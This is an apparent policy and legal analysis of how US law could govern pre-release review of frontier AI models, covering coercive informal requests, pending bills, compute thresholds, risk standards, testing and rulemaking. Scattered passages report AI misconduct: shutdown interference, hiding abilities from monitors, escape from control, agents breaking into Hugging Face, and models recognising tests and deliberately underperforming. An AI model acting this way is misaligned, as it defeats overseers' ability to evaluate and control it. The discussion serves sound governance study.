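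A government request can amount to an order even when it has no legal force. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done. The commission had no power to ban a book, and the distributors were legally free to ignore it. The Supreme Court still held that this was an unconstitutional system of censorship, because people do not lightly disregard an official's thinly veiled threat.

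In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator had offered an insurer leniency for unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this would violate the First Amendment if true. Officials may criticise and persuade, but they may not use their power over one party to punish or suppress another's speech. The lower courts had distinguished persuasion from coercion by looking at the official's wording and tone, the official's regulatory authority, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The Supreme Court found these factors useful but treated none as decisive.

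OpenAI's case is a close one on these factors. The request to limit GPT-5.6 was apparently polite, and there is no public evidence that anyone threatened the company at the time. But officials didn't need to mention consequences, because OpenAI had already seen what could follow a refusal. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix Fable or withdraw it, and turned to export controls when Anthropic refused. Officials approached OpenAI about two weeks later.

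This may not help a developer much in court. Both precedents protect speech, so they cover a request to postpone a product only if releasing a model counts as speech. They would apply more easily if officials were punishing Anthropic for its public position on military uses of AI, because that position is plainly speech. A developer that wins on the law may still not recover damages. In 2025, after *Vullo* returned to the appeals court, the judges held that the regulator was immune from damages because earlier law had not been clear enough.

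A government can do a good deal to make its requests voluntary by putting them in writing, having them come from an office with no power to punish, and stating that a refusal will not affect licences, contracts or investigations. Kessler did the opposite when he reminded developers of his bureau's tools.

### What the bills in Congress would provide

Three pending bills take different approaches. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the House by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model in an emergency. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), proposed in the Senate by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal,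 a Democrat, would make testing compulsory.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A present or impending catastrophic risk | A serious incident that has already occurred | Training with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Decision-maker | Secretary of commerce | Secretary of homeland security | Secretary of energy |
| Time limit | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable | None | None for a test; the programme ends after seven years |
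| Court review | District court in Washington, as a rule only after a final order | Federal appeals court in Washington, on a petition filed within 60 days | No special provision |
| Latest recorded status | In House committees, September 2026 | Introduced 23 July 2026 | In a Senate committee since 29 September 2025 |

The FRONTIER Act's trigger is a catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, crimes or cyberattacks that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or escape from control. Help with a weapon counts only if it is not publicly available. Hoefer distinguishes controls on whatever a model can do from controls on what it adds to abilities that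 are already available, and the bill takes the second approach to weapons. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the secretary could not have suspended Fable based on that report.

The bill would also close most of the other routes officials could use to restrict a model. Section 8 makes its emergency orders the only means by which any federal official, including the president, may limit a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. It covers any action with that "purpose or effect", which arguably includes a request like the one to OpenAI. But whether Section 8 rules out other means depends on the ground that officials give. In his letter, Lutnick cited diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary might call that a different ground and keep using export law. The drafters could remove the doubt by naming the export statute.

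The FRONTIER Act would have the largest developers hire private verifiers, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess their safety practices. It does not require approval before release. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary must consult a new under secretary for AI security, but may act against that official's advice.

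Lieu's bill lets the secretary issue an order only after a "covered incident" outside testing, such as a system interfering with its own shutdown, concealing its abilities from a monitor, or causing at least ten deaths through conduct its makers did not intend. The bill therefore can't be used to hold back a model that nobody has used yet. It also sets no end date for orders. A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and if the secretary does not decide within five days, the request is denied.

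The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is closest to pre-deployment review, and it separates testing from restriction almost completely. A developer must take part in the Energy Department's tests and hand over code, training data and weights on request. If it doesn't, it may not deploy the model, and faces a fine of at least $1 million a day if it does. But the department can't refuse a release because the results are bad. It reports the risks to the developer and recommends to Congress a permanent system, which may include licensing. The bill sets no deadline for completing a test and lets the secretary ask for whatever material is "necessary", so an official who wanted to stop a release could keep asking for more.

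None of the three would create a routine examination that ends in approval or refusal. Congress would come fairly close if it combined the Senate bill's testing duty with the FRONTIER Act's emergency power.

Congress has not moved quickly. The FRONTIER Act was introduced on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), the same day as Lieu's Kill Switch Act (official bill record, 2026). Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing AI systems, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. By mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged the chance of legislation before the November elections "essentially shut". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from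 erecting guardrails* (2026) cited President Trump's continuing opposition to regulation. As of June, LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* showed no action on the older Senate bill since its referral to committee. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### The need for clear authorisation

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that an approval system for AI models would therefore need a new statute.

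The Supreme Court's tariff decision of February 2026, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, supports them, though less directly than it might seem. The president had imposed tariffs under a 1977 emergency law that allows him to "regulate" imports. The Court held, six to three, that the law did not authorise tariffs. Only Chief Justice Roberts and two colleagues relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting, argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

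Government lawyers defending an export letter would presumably repeat Kavanaugh's argument. They could add that Congress clearly authorised export controls, that it appears to have accepted the deemed export rule, and that a letter to one company is a much smaller matter than tariffs on most of the country's imports. These points are fair for a single letter but weaken as letters accumulate, because a department that decided by letter which frontier models could be sold would be licensing a whole industry. A challenger might not need the doctrine, since the government also loses if answering a prompt is not a "release" in the ordinary meaning of the regulations.

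### When a licence restrains speech

A new statute could authorise the review, but it would not solve the free speech problem. An order that forbids speech before it takes place is a prior restraint, and American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints. Whether a model licence is a prior restraint depends on whether releasing a model counts as speech.

The closest precedent also concerned export licences. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged a requirement to obtain a licence before publishing an encryption program called Snuffle. A district court agreed that his code was speech. An appeals panel also ruled for him in 1999, holding that the licensing scheme restrained the publication of source code without adequate safeguards. The court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place. Mark and Scher stress that the case is therefore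 not binding precedent, and that the appeals judges did not extend protection to object code, which machines can run but people can barely understand. They conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. The comparison with object code supports their conclusion about weights, since nobody can read a list of several hundred billion numbers.

Scholars disagree more sharply about outputs. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that a model has no rights of its own, but that the Constitution protects much of what it writes because its builders and readers have rights. Peter Salib replied in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that an answer nobody composed or foresaw is not any person's expression. Mark and Scher take a middle position, expecting protection where a person uses a model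 as a tool to write something. The central dispute is whether a reader's interest in receiving information is enough to justify protection when no human is speaking.

If courts decide that a release is protected speech, the reviewer will probably have to meet the standard of *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that licensed films. The Court required three safeguards. To block a film, the censor must go to court and prove that it is unprotected. Any restraint before the court rules must be brief and only preserve the existing situation. The court must decide promptly.

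The FRONTIER Act would not pass that test as drafted. The secretary has to justify an order at a hearing within the Commerce Department, but the developer has to start the lawsuit. Unless it is challenging the constitutionality of the Act itself, it can't sue until the order is final. The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days. A provisional order could last more than twice as long before a court looked at the evidence.

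The government could reasonably reply by citing *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), which held that a city did not need the *Freedman* procedures to require permits for large events in a park, because it was not judging what anyone would say there. A review limited to whether a model can break into networks or help build a weapon resembles a park permit more than film censorship. Mark and Scher also expect courts to uphold an approval system with adequate procedures. *Thomas* would not protect a review of a model's political opinions, which is a good reason to put the permitted grounds in the statute.

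### What an authorising statute must settle

A legislature that wants a review to survive its first serious challenge has to decide at least the following:

- what the reviewer may demand from a developer, including weights, training data and interviews with staff, and how early it may demand them;
- whether a developer may release a model while testing is unfinished, and what happens if the reviewer is late;
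- which findings permit a restriction, and whether the danger must exceed what other available models already make possible;
- which official may restrict a model, and whether that official needs a written technical assessment or the testers' agreement;
- whether "release" covers published weights, remote access, individual answers and the developer's own internal use;
- whether an order may single out users by nationality, or must apply to everybody;
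- when an order expires, and what new evidence a renewal requires;
- which court hears a challenge, how soon, and whether the government or the developer has to bring the case;
- which grounds officials may never use, such as a model's political views or its developer's quarrels with the government;
- whether export controls, sanctions and informal requests remain available for the same danger once the statute is in force.

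## Deciding which models are reviewed and what they must show

A statute that authorises review must specify which models are reviewed and what standard they must meet to pass. Legislatures have so far paid more attention to the first question. California, New York and the European Union have set thresholds in law, mainly to decide which developers must assess and disclose risks. A reviewer with the power to refuse a release could use the same thresholds.

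California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The final version of New York's RAISE Act uses California's figures, according to New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

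The EU's threshold is ten times lower, but exceeding it only creates a presumption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations matches the most advanced models and so carries "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may contest the presumption. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and impose fines.

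| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| Company size | Fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Not a criterion |
| Model below the compute line | Outside the law | Outside the law | The Commission can designate it |
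| Model above the line that seems harmless | Covered | Covered | The developer can ask for release from the extra duties |
| Who changes the figure | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state office | Commission |

### Training compute

Training compute appeals to legislators because a developer can estimate it before training starts and a data centre operator can check it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists both advantages but advises against using compute alone. Compute predicts harm poorly, partly because it doesn't reflect how many people will use a model.

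Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research shows that models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. The threshold was a rough proxy for the next generation of models, and it soon became less accurate. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before answering and does better on many tasks when it has more computing power to reason with. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, even though it almost certainly fell below the threshold.

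A developer can also deliberately stay below the compute threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four methods that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and using more compute on each answer. SB 53 prevents some of these methods from working by adding up all the compute a company uses in developing a model. If the company uses 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on a base model and another 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> on reinforcement learning, it has crossed the threshold. But none of the laws that *Beyond Training* compares imposes a duty based on the compute a model uses to answer.

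Distillation is harder to deal with, because the copy needs far less training than the original. The New York State Senate's earlier version of the RAISE Act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for it cost more than $5 million, but the final Act has no such clause. Enforcement may also get harder. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that developers might learn to spread a large training run over many small, unmonitored computing clusters. Officials might then not find out that the model is over the legal limit.

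Even an honest developer may have trouble adding up the compute used to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed training runs or the compute used to generate artificial training data. Regulators could settle these questions, but two states might settle them differently, and companies would have an incentive to choose whichever method kept them just below the threshold.

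Thresholds also become too broad over time. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary models exceed them and take up inspectors' attention. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend new definitions every year from 2027, but only the Legislature can adopt them, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes.

### Measured capability and company size

A capability threshold is closer to what a reviewer wants to know. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also defines it by capability and sets no compute figure. These definitions keep up with progress without being revised. But a model can drop out of coverage because its rivals have improved, even though it is as dangerous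 as before. SB 53's findings state that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks. A review therefore also needs a fixed capability threshold, such as the ability to break into a defended network without human help.

Under a capability threshold, developers would have to plan without knowing whether they faced a review, because nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists. They could also evade the threshold by submitting an early, weaker version, or by training the model to do badly on tests they recognised.

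Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover companies instead of models, including any company whose annual spending on AI research or computing passed a certain amount. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier. Such a rule would still work if training methods changed, and spending on that scale is hard to hide. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* objects that a rule based on a developer's size could miss a small company with an influential model, and gives the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example.

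Revenue is a worse measure of size than spending. SB 53 counts the previous year's revenue, so a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell yet could train the most capable model in the world and still count as small. It would still have to publish a basic transparency report, which the law requires of any developer over the compute threshold, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The law also counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a parent company can't get under the revenue threshold by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary.

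*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that researchers disagree about whether compute thresholds are useful, and suggests combining compute with test results. A reasonable arrangement would use compute or spending to decide who must notify the reviewer, and a short capability test to decide which models get a full review. The reviewer would also need the power to designate a model that both measures missed, as the European Commission can. The reviewer should publish criteria for using this power, because otherwise an official could use it against any company at any time.

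### Open, foreign and modified models

Open-weight models have the strongest case for review before release because nobody can recall them afterwards. The EU exempts them from some paperwork but not from the duties that come with systemic risk. The American framework leaves them out. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* says the framework was also never likely to reach Chinese laboratories, which have little reason to seek the administration's goodwill. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models overlap heavily. The United States could therefore delay a closed American model while anyone could download a Chinese one of similar ability.

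*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes basing the level of testing on how an open model's capabilities compare with those of the best closed models. An open model that surpasses them would get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well behind them would get a simplified evaluation.

Governments have some power over foreign companies that want to sell in their markets. The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a model there, wherever it is based. Such rules cannot prevent somebody from downloading weights from a server abroad, but a reviewer can still test the model after release, warn its users, and take it into account when judging domestic models.

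Carpenter asks when an adapted model becomes a new product. In the EU, the answer depends on who adapted it. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, the original developer's later changes are always treated as part of the same model. Another company becomes the provider of a new model only if its changes use more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

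The one-third rule spares the many small firms that adapt models for ordinary purposes. But it misses the most worrying change, the removal of safeguards from an open model, because that takes very little computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1 percent of the compute of the original training. A reviewer should therefore test an open model as though its safeguards were gone. For the original developer's updates, SB 53 requires a new report on a "substantially modified" model but lets the developer define "substantially" in its safety framework. A reviewer with the power to refuse would need to define the term itself.

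### What a model must show

The reviewer needs a standard to judge each model by. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), organisations in other industries usually decide how much risk is acceptable before they measure it. A reviewer who measures first and chooses the standard afterwards can justify almost any decision.

An absolute standard limits the total risk from a model, for example to a one in 10,000 chance per year of a disaster of a given size. The public would most like to know this total risk, but *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that catastrophes are too rare and depend too much on circumstances to provide good estimates of it.

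Added risk, which the literature calls marginal risk, is easier to estimate:

added risk = risk with the model released − risk without it.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a way to estimate how much language models add to the risk of an attack. Analysts describe how the attack would unfold and estimate each part of the scenario for attackers without language models, using historical rates, incident reports and expert opinion. They then repeat the estimates for attackers with language models. The method works less well for the risk of a model escaping its developer's control, because there is no earlier version of that risk to compare it with. The result should also be an absolute number rather than a percentage increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is much worse than a 5 percent rise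 in deaths from shark attacks, which kill far fewer people.

Under a standard based on safeguards, a model may be capable of dangerous things, and the reviewer judges how well the developer has prevented users from getting it to do them. The dispute over Fable was mostly about this. Every model would probably fail if safeguards had to be unbreakable, so the standard must specify how much effort an attack should take and how much a successful attacker may gain. The developer can present its evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes developers' frameworks that already use safety cases and account for the chance that somebody will get around the safeguards. The reviewer still has to attack the safeguards itself, because the developer chose what went into the argument.

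### Equal treatment and the ratchet

An added-risk standard particularly appeals to anyone worried about politicised decisions. Suppose two laboratories have equally capable models with equally good safeguards, and one model is already on sale. If the reviewer refuses to approve the other, it must identify a difference between them or admit that it is treating like cases differently. Anthropic made this kind of comparison when it defended Fable.

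A review's result depends heavily on what the reviewer compares the model with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the riskiest models now available. If the baseline includes current models, every release can look safe while total risk keeps growing.

For example, suppose the chance of a major AI-assisted attack is 1 percent a year, and the reviewer approves any model that adds no more than 0.2 percentage points. After ten releases the chance could be 3 percent, although every model passed. A limit of 10 percent growth per release would be worse in the long run, because each permitted increase is bigger than the last. The chance could reach about 2.6 percent after ten releases and 6.7 percent after twenty, compared with 5 percent after twenty under the fixed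 limit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of such exponential growth, and considers it especially bad policy to judge each open-weight release against the one before.

Developers' own rules make the problem more likely. Williams and colleagues found that in October 2025 six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had frameworks that took some account of competitors' models. Some of these let a company reduce its safeguards if a rival released a similar model with weaker ones. The companies reasoned that this would hardly change the total risk. Williams and colleagues reply that a company can rarely check a rival's safeguards, that some harms grow with the number of users, and that people might combine two models to do something neither could do alone. They also doubt that a regulator would let an airline relax its safety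 measures because more passengers had died on a competitor's flights.

A government that has tested both models can compare them more reliably than either company can. But it should not hold developers only to their own frameworks, because developers can rewrite them. *Silent Revision* (2026) records one company changing its response to high-risk models from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations".

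A fixed baseline prevents small increases from adding up unchecked. If the reviewer in the example compared every model with the technology of 2023 and allowed a total increase of 0.5 points, the third release would fail. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already do something like this in their definition of catastrophic risk. The definition excludes information a model gives out if the public can get it from "a source other than a foundation model", so a laboratory cannot excuse its model by showing that another laboratory's model gives out the same information.

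But every new model will eventually fail a fixed baseline, even when anyone can download the same abilities for free. Refusing a model then does little for safety but greatly harms one company. The best compromise is probably to use the fixed baseline to decide whether an ability is dangerous enough to need safeguards, and to compare the model with current ones before restricting it. If an approved model turns out to be just as dangerous, the reviewer should be equally strict with both and reopen the earlier approval instead of approving the new model.

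### How the government institutes test

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute test models by agreement with the developers, and neither can block a release. Under earlier names, they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and the strength of its safeguards. Williams and colleagues cite the British institute's report as an example of comparing a model with its predecessor. The institutes published their findings after the release and called them preliminary because their time and resources were limited.

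Government testers still get only a short time with models. CAISI's last round of tests on GPT-5.6 took less than two weeks, and Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, says the 30-day limit in the 2026 order was reportedly 90 days in earlier drafts. The firm also notes that, under the order, officials share results with the developer only "as appropriate". The public may learn even less. It heard about CAISI's favourable opinion of Fable's safeguards from Anthropic.

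The British institute has said since its early days that it does not aim to certify any system as safe. That is sensible, because testers can show that a model has an ability, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the model lacks it. A reviewer that decides on releases has to approve or reject a model, but it should claim only that an approved model met a stated standard in stated tests.

Tests have also become harder to interpret. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A low score on a hacking test may mean that the model can't hack or that it recognised the test and held back, while a high score may mean that it found a shortcut. Testers can disguise some tests as ordinary work and compare the results with those from undisguised tests. If the model behaves worse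 when the test is disguised, the reviewer should give the disguised test more weight.

### Why one failed test should not mean refusal

Even a good test will raise many false alarms if few models are dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer examines 40 models a year and 4 of them are dangerous. Its test catches 90 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 15 percent of the other 36. In an average year, it catches 3.6 dangerous models and wrongly flags 5.4 harmless ones. About 60 percent of the flags are therefore false, and a reviewer who refused every flagged model would mostly be refusing harmless ones.

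This happens because harmless models outnumber dangerous ones by nine to one. If 20 of the 40 were dangerous, the same test would flag 18 dangerous models and 3 harmless ones, so only one flag in seven would be false. The share of false flags rises if dangerous models recognize the test and hold back. If the test caught only 60 percent of them, it would find 2.4 of the original 4, and 69 percent of the flags would be false.

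The remedy is to give flagged models a second test before refusing any of them. The table assumes that the second test is as accurate as the first and that the two tests' errors are independent.

| | One test | Two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged, out of 4 | 3.6 | 3.24 |
| Harmless models flagged, out of 36 | 5.4 | 0.81 |
| Share of flags that are false | 60% | 20% |
| Dangerous models missed | 0.4 | 0.76 |

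The reviewer would need to run the second test on only nine models a year, and false refusals would fall from 5.4 to fewer than one, but the reviewer would miss nearly twice as many dangerous models. For the gravest risks, a model that fails one test and passes the other should therefore get further examination or stronger safeguards rather than automatic release. Failing the first test can justify a brief hold while officials run the second, but it is weak evidence for a refusal.

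The hard part of designing a second test is making it independent of the first. If the first test flags a model because its questions measure ordinary programming skill instead of hacking skill, a second batch of similar questions will repeat the error, so the second test should use another method. One possibility is a human-uplift study, which compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends such studies for measuring added risk.

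### Public criteria and secret questions

A reviewer can publish the standard for a model review but keep the exact test secret, just as a driving test has a public syllabus but a route that candidates don't know. For example, the reviewer could announce that a model needs extra safeguards if, without human help, it takes over a simulated company network in at least three out of ten attempts. It would also publish the type of network, the tools the model may use and the time allowed, but not the actual network or its flaws.

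The exact questions are secret because the developer wants a low score. If it knew them, it could train the model to fail those questions and leave the underlying ability intact. If it knows only the criterion, it can still build its own practice networks and predict the result fairly well, which it needs to do for planning. SB 53 sets similar aims for the California Department of Technology's review of the law's definitions. Developers should be able to tell before training whether a definition applies to them, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer.

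Someone outside the reviewing office still has to check that the secret questions match the public criterion. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under the 2026 order the NSA's director both sets and applies the classified standard, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on funding from the developers.

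Officials could also publish a cryptographic hash of each test before using it. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if the file changes. An inspector with the right clearance could later use the hash to confirm that two companies' models faced the same questions. When officials retire a set of questions, they could publish the harmless ones so developers and researchers can judge whether the test measured what the criterion described.

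## Making the rules with public comment

Published criteria can still be bad, or favor the companies the reviewer consulted. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the American framework in 2026, but the public has not yet seen even the final version. Notice and comment, the APA's usual procedure for making rules, lets anyone read and comment on a draft. It applies to general rules, such as the threshold for review or the standard a model must meet, not to decisions about a single model.

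### What the procedure requires

Section 553 of title 5, reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, sets out how an agency makes rules. The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, giving its legal authority and either the substance of the proposed rule or a description of the issues. Anyone interested may then send data, views or arguments. The agency considers them and publishes the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. The section also includes exceptions and a right to petition for a rule's amendment or repeal.

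Courts have also required agencies to disclose the data behind their proposed rules. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), cement makers challenged limits on pollution from new plants. The Environmental Protection Agency had relied on tests whose details it released only after adopting the limits. The federal appeals court in Washington sent the rule back because nobody can usefully criticise data only the agency has seen. In 2008 the same court applied this principle to the Federal Communications Commission, which had blacked out parts of the staff studies it relied on. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, objected that the text of section 553 contains no such duty. A statute on model review should therefore state the duty expressly and specify what officials must publish when some evidence is secret.

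The agency must also answer every significant comment, which roughly means any comment that, if true, would be a reason to change the rule. Suppose the agency proposes to require extra safeguards for any model that takes over a simulated network in three out of ten attempts. If a commenter shows that an old, free hacking program succeeds as often, officials must respond to that point. They can use a single paragraph to answer 10,000 letters that say only that AI is dangerous.

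Section 553 lets an agency skip publishing a proposed rule if it names everyone subject to the rule and they receive the proposal personally or otherwise have actual notice of it. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials could meet this condition with a handful of emails. Everyone else would still have the right to comment but would not know about the draft, so a statute should require publication in every case.

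The APA sets no timetable for rulemaking. Agencies commonly allow 30 to 60 days for comments, but most of the work comes before and after. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, traced 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. Those were important rules, and a narrow one should take less time. But developers could release several frontier models during even a one-year rulemaking. Anthropic, for example, announced Mythos in April 2026 and released Mythos 5 in June.

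Mark and Scher worry that capabilities and safety techniques will change faster than an agency can gather the evidence for a rule about them. They suggest that Congress exempt an AI regulator from review by the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which ordinarily checks significant rules before publication. Congress could do so expressly, or set a deadline that leaves no time for the review. That would speed up rulemaking and remove one chance to politicise it, though other departments would lose a chance to spot conflicts with their own rules.

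### Faster routes and their price

An agency may skip prior public comment for "good cause", when the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026) explain in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* that courts treat this as an emergency power and read it narrowly. The attorney general's 1947 manual gave the example of an air crash investigation showing that a safety rule must change at once. Evidence that attackers are already using a new model ability against hospitals would probably qualify, but a general wish to keep up with AI would not.

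A court that rejects the agency's reasons for skipping advance public comment may nullify the rule. Coghlan (2025), in *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking*, notes that this is less likely if the agency takes comments afterwards and then issues a replacement rule. Agencies usually begin that process with an interim final rule, which takes effect before they take comments.

Many interim rules are never followed by a final rule. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) examined 116 interim final rules with large economic effects that agencies issued without a prior proposal between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies claimed good cause for 82 of them and asked for comments on all but one. They followed only 52 with a final rule. When they did, they nearly always documented their consideration of the comments. Many of the 116 dealt with the pandemic, and some of the programmes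 they covered may have ended before a final rule was worth writing.

Seidenfeld (2023) warns that the final rule may also be worse than one made in the usual order. Once officials have defended a rule and companies have spent money complying with it, neither has much reason to start again. Outsiders also can't count on a court to correct a bad interim rule. Hart-Curran and Kranz report that in July 2026 the appeals court in Washington dismissed a challenge to an interim EPA rule on steel plants because the agency had since replaced it after taking comments. The judges said they could give no meaningful relief even if EPA had lacked good cause. Five months passed between the two rules, and newer models can overtake a frontier model in that time.

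A direct final rule takes effect on a stated date unless somebody objects, in which case the agency withdraws it. Somebody nearly always objects in this field, so the procedure suits little other than corrections.

The exception for military and foreign affairs looks better suited to frontier models, and the government has tried to widen it. In March 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared that every federal control on who and what may cross the country's borders, including data and technology, is a foreign affairs function under the APA, whichever agency imposes it (Federal Register, 2025). A developer whose model answers a prompt from abroad sends data across the border, so on this view a reviewer could make many of its rules without public comment.

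Claussen and Meyer (2025), in *The Trump Admin's Attempt to Redefine a 'Foreign Affairs Function'*, expect courts to reject the claim, since judges decide for themselves what the statute means. They suggest the administration made the claim because courts set aside 192 of 246 challenged agency actions during President Trump's first term, mostly over procedure or poor reasoning. Donohue (2026), in *The National Security Administrative State*, finds that courts have narrowed the exception over time. A federal judge in Washington narrowed it again in 2026, in a case about immigration appeals, observing that the government's theory would cover almost any immigration rule. The government has appealed.

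The same judge rejected much of the government's other argument, that its rule was merely procedural. The rule gave most people ten days to appeal and made dismissal the normal outcome. A reviewer of AI models should expect similar trouble in court if it gives developers too little time to make their case and calls the deadline internal procedure.

The Export Control Reform Act already has its own exemption from the APA, so Rubio's determination would change little for the Commerce Department's export rules, a former official told Export Compliance Daily (*Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review*). A government that builds model review on export law can therefore avoid notice and comment, but doing so gives up a chance to learn, before the rule takes effect, that a developer cannot tell foreign users from American ones.

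Finally, an agency can act quickly by issuing guidance, which explains how it interprets a law or generally intends to use its discretion. It can do this without taking public comment. But guidance cannot create a new legal duty, and a court may strike it down if officials apply it as though it did. Guidance is therefore useful for explaining, for example, which updates the reviewer regards as a new model, but it is a poor basis for refusing a model.

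### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. This interim final rule required licences to export advanced chips and, for the first time, the weights of the most advanced models. It had taken effect two days earlier, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. That was also the deadline for public comments.

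Neither date mattered, because on 13 May Commerce issued a press release calling the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and announcing that it had told its staff not to enforce it. The web page described the rescission as "announced", while the attached document described it as "initiated". GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision that Senator Elizabeth Warren requested, shows that the rule had not been rescinded, although people have generally spoken of it that way since the press release. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun the process, and the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in April 2026.

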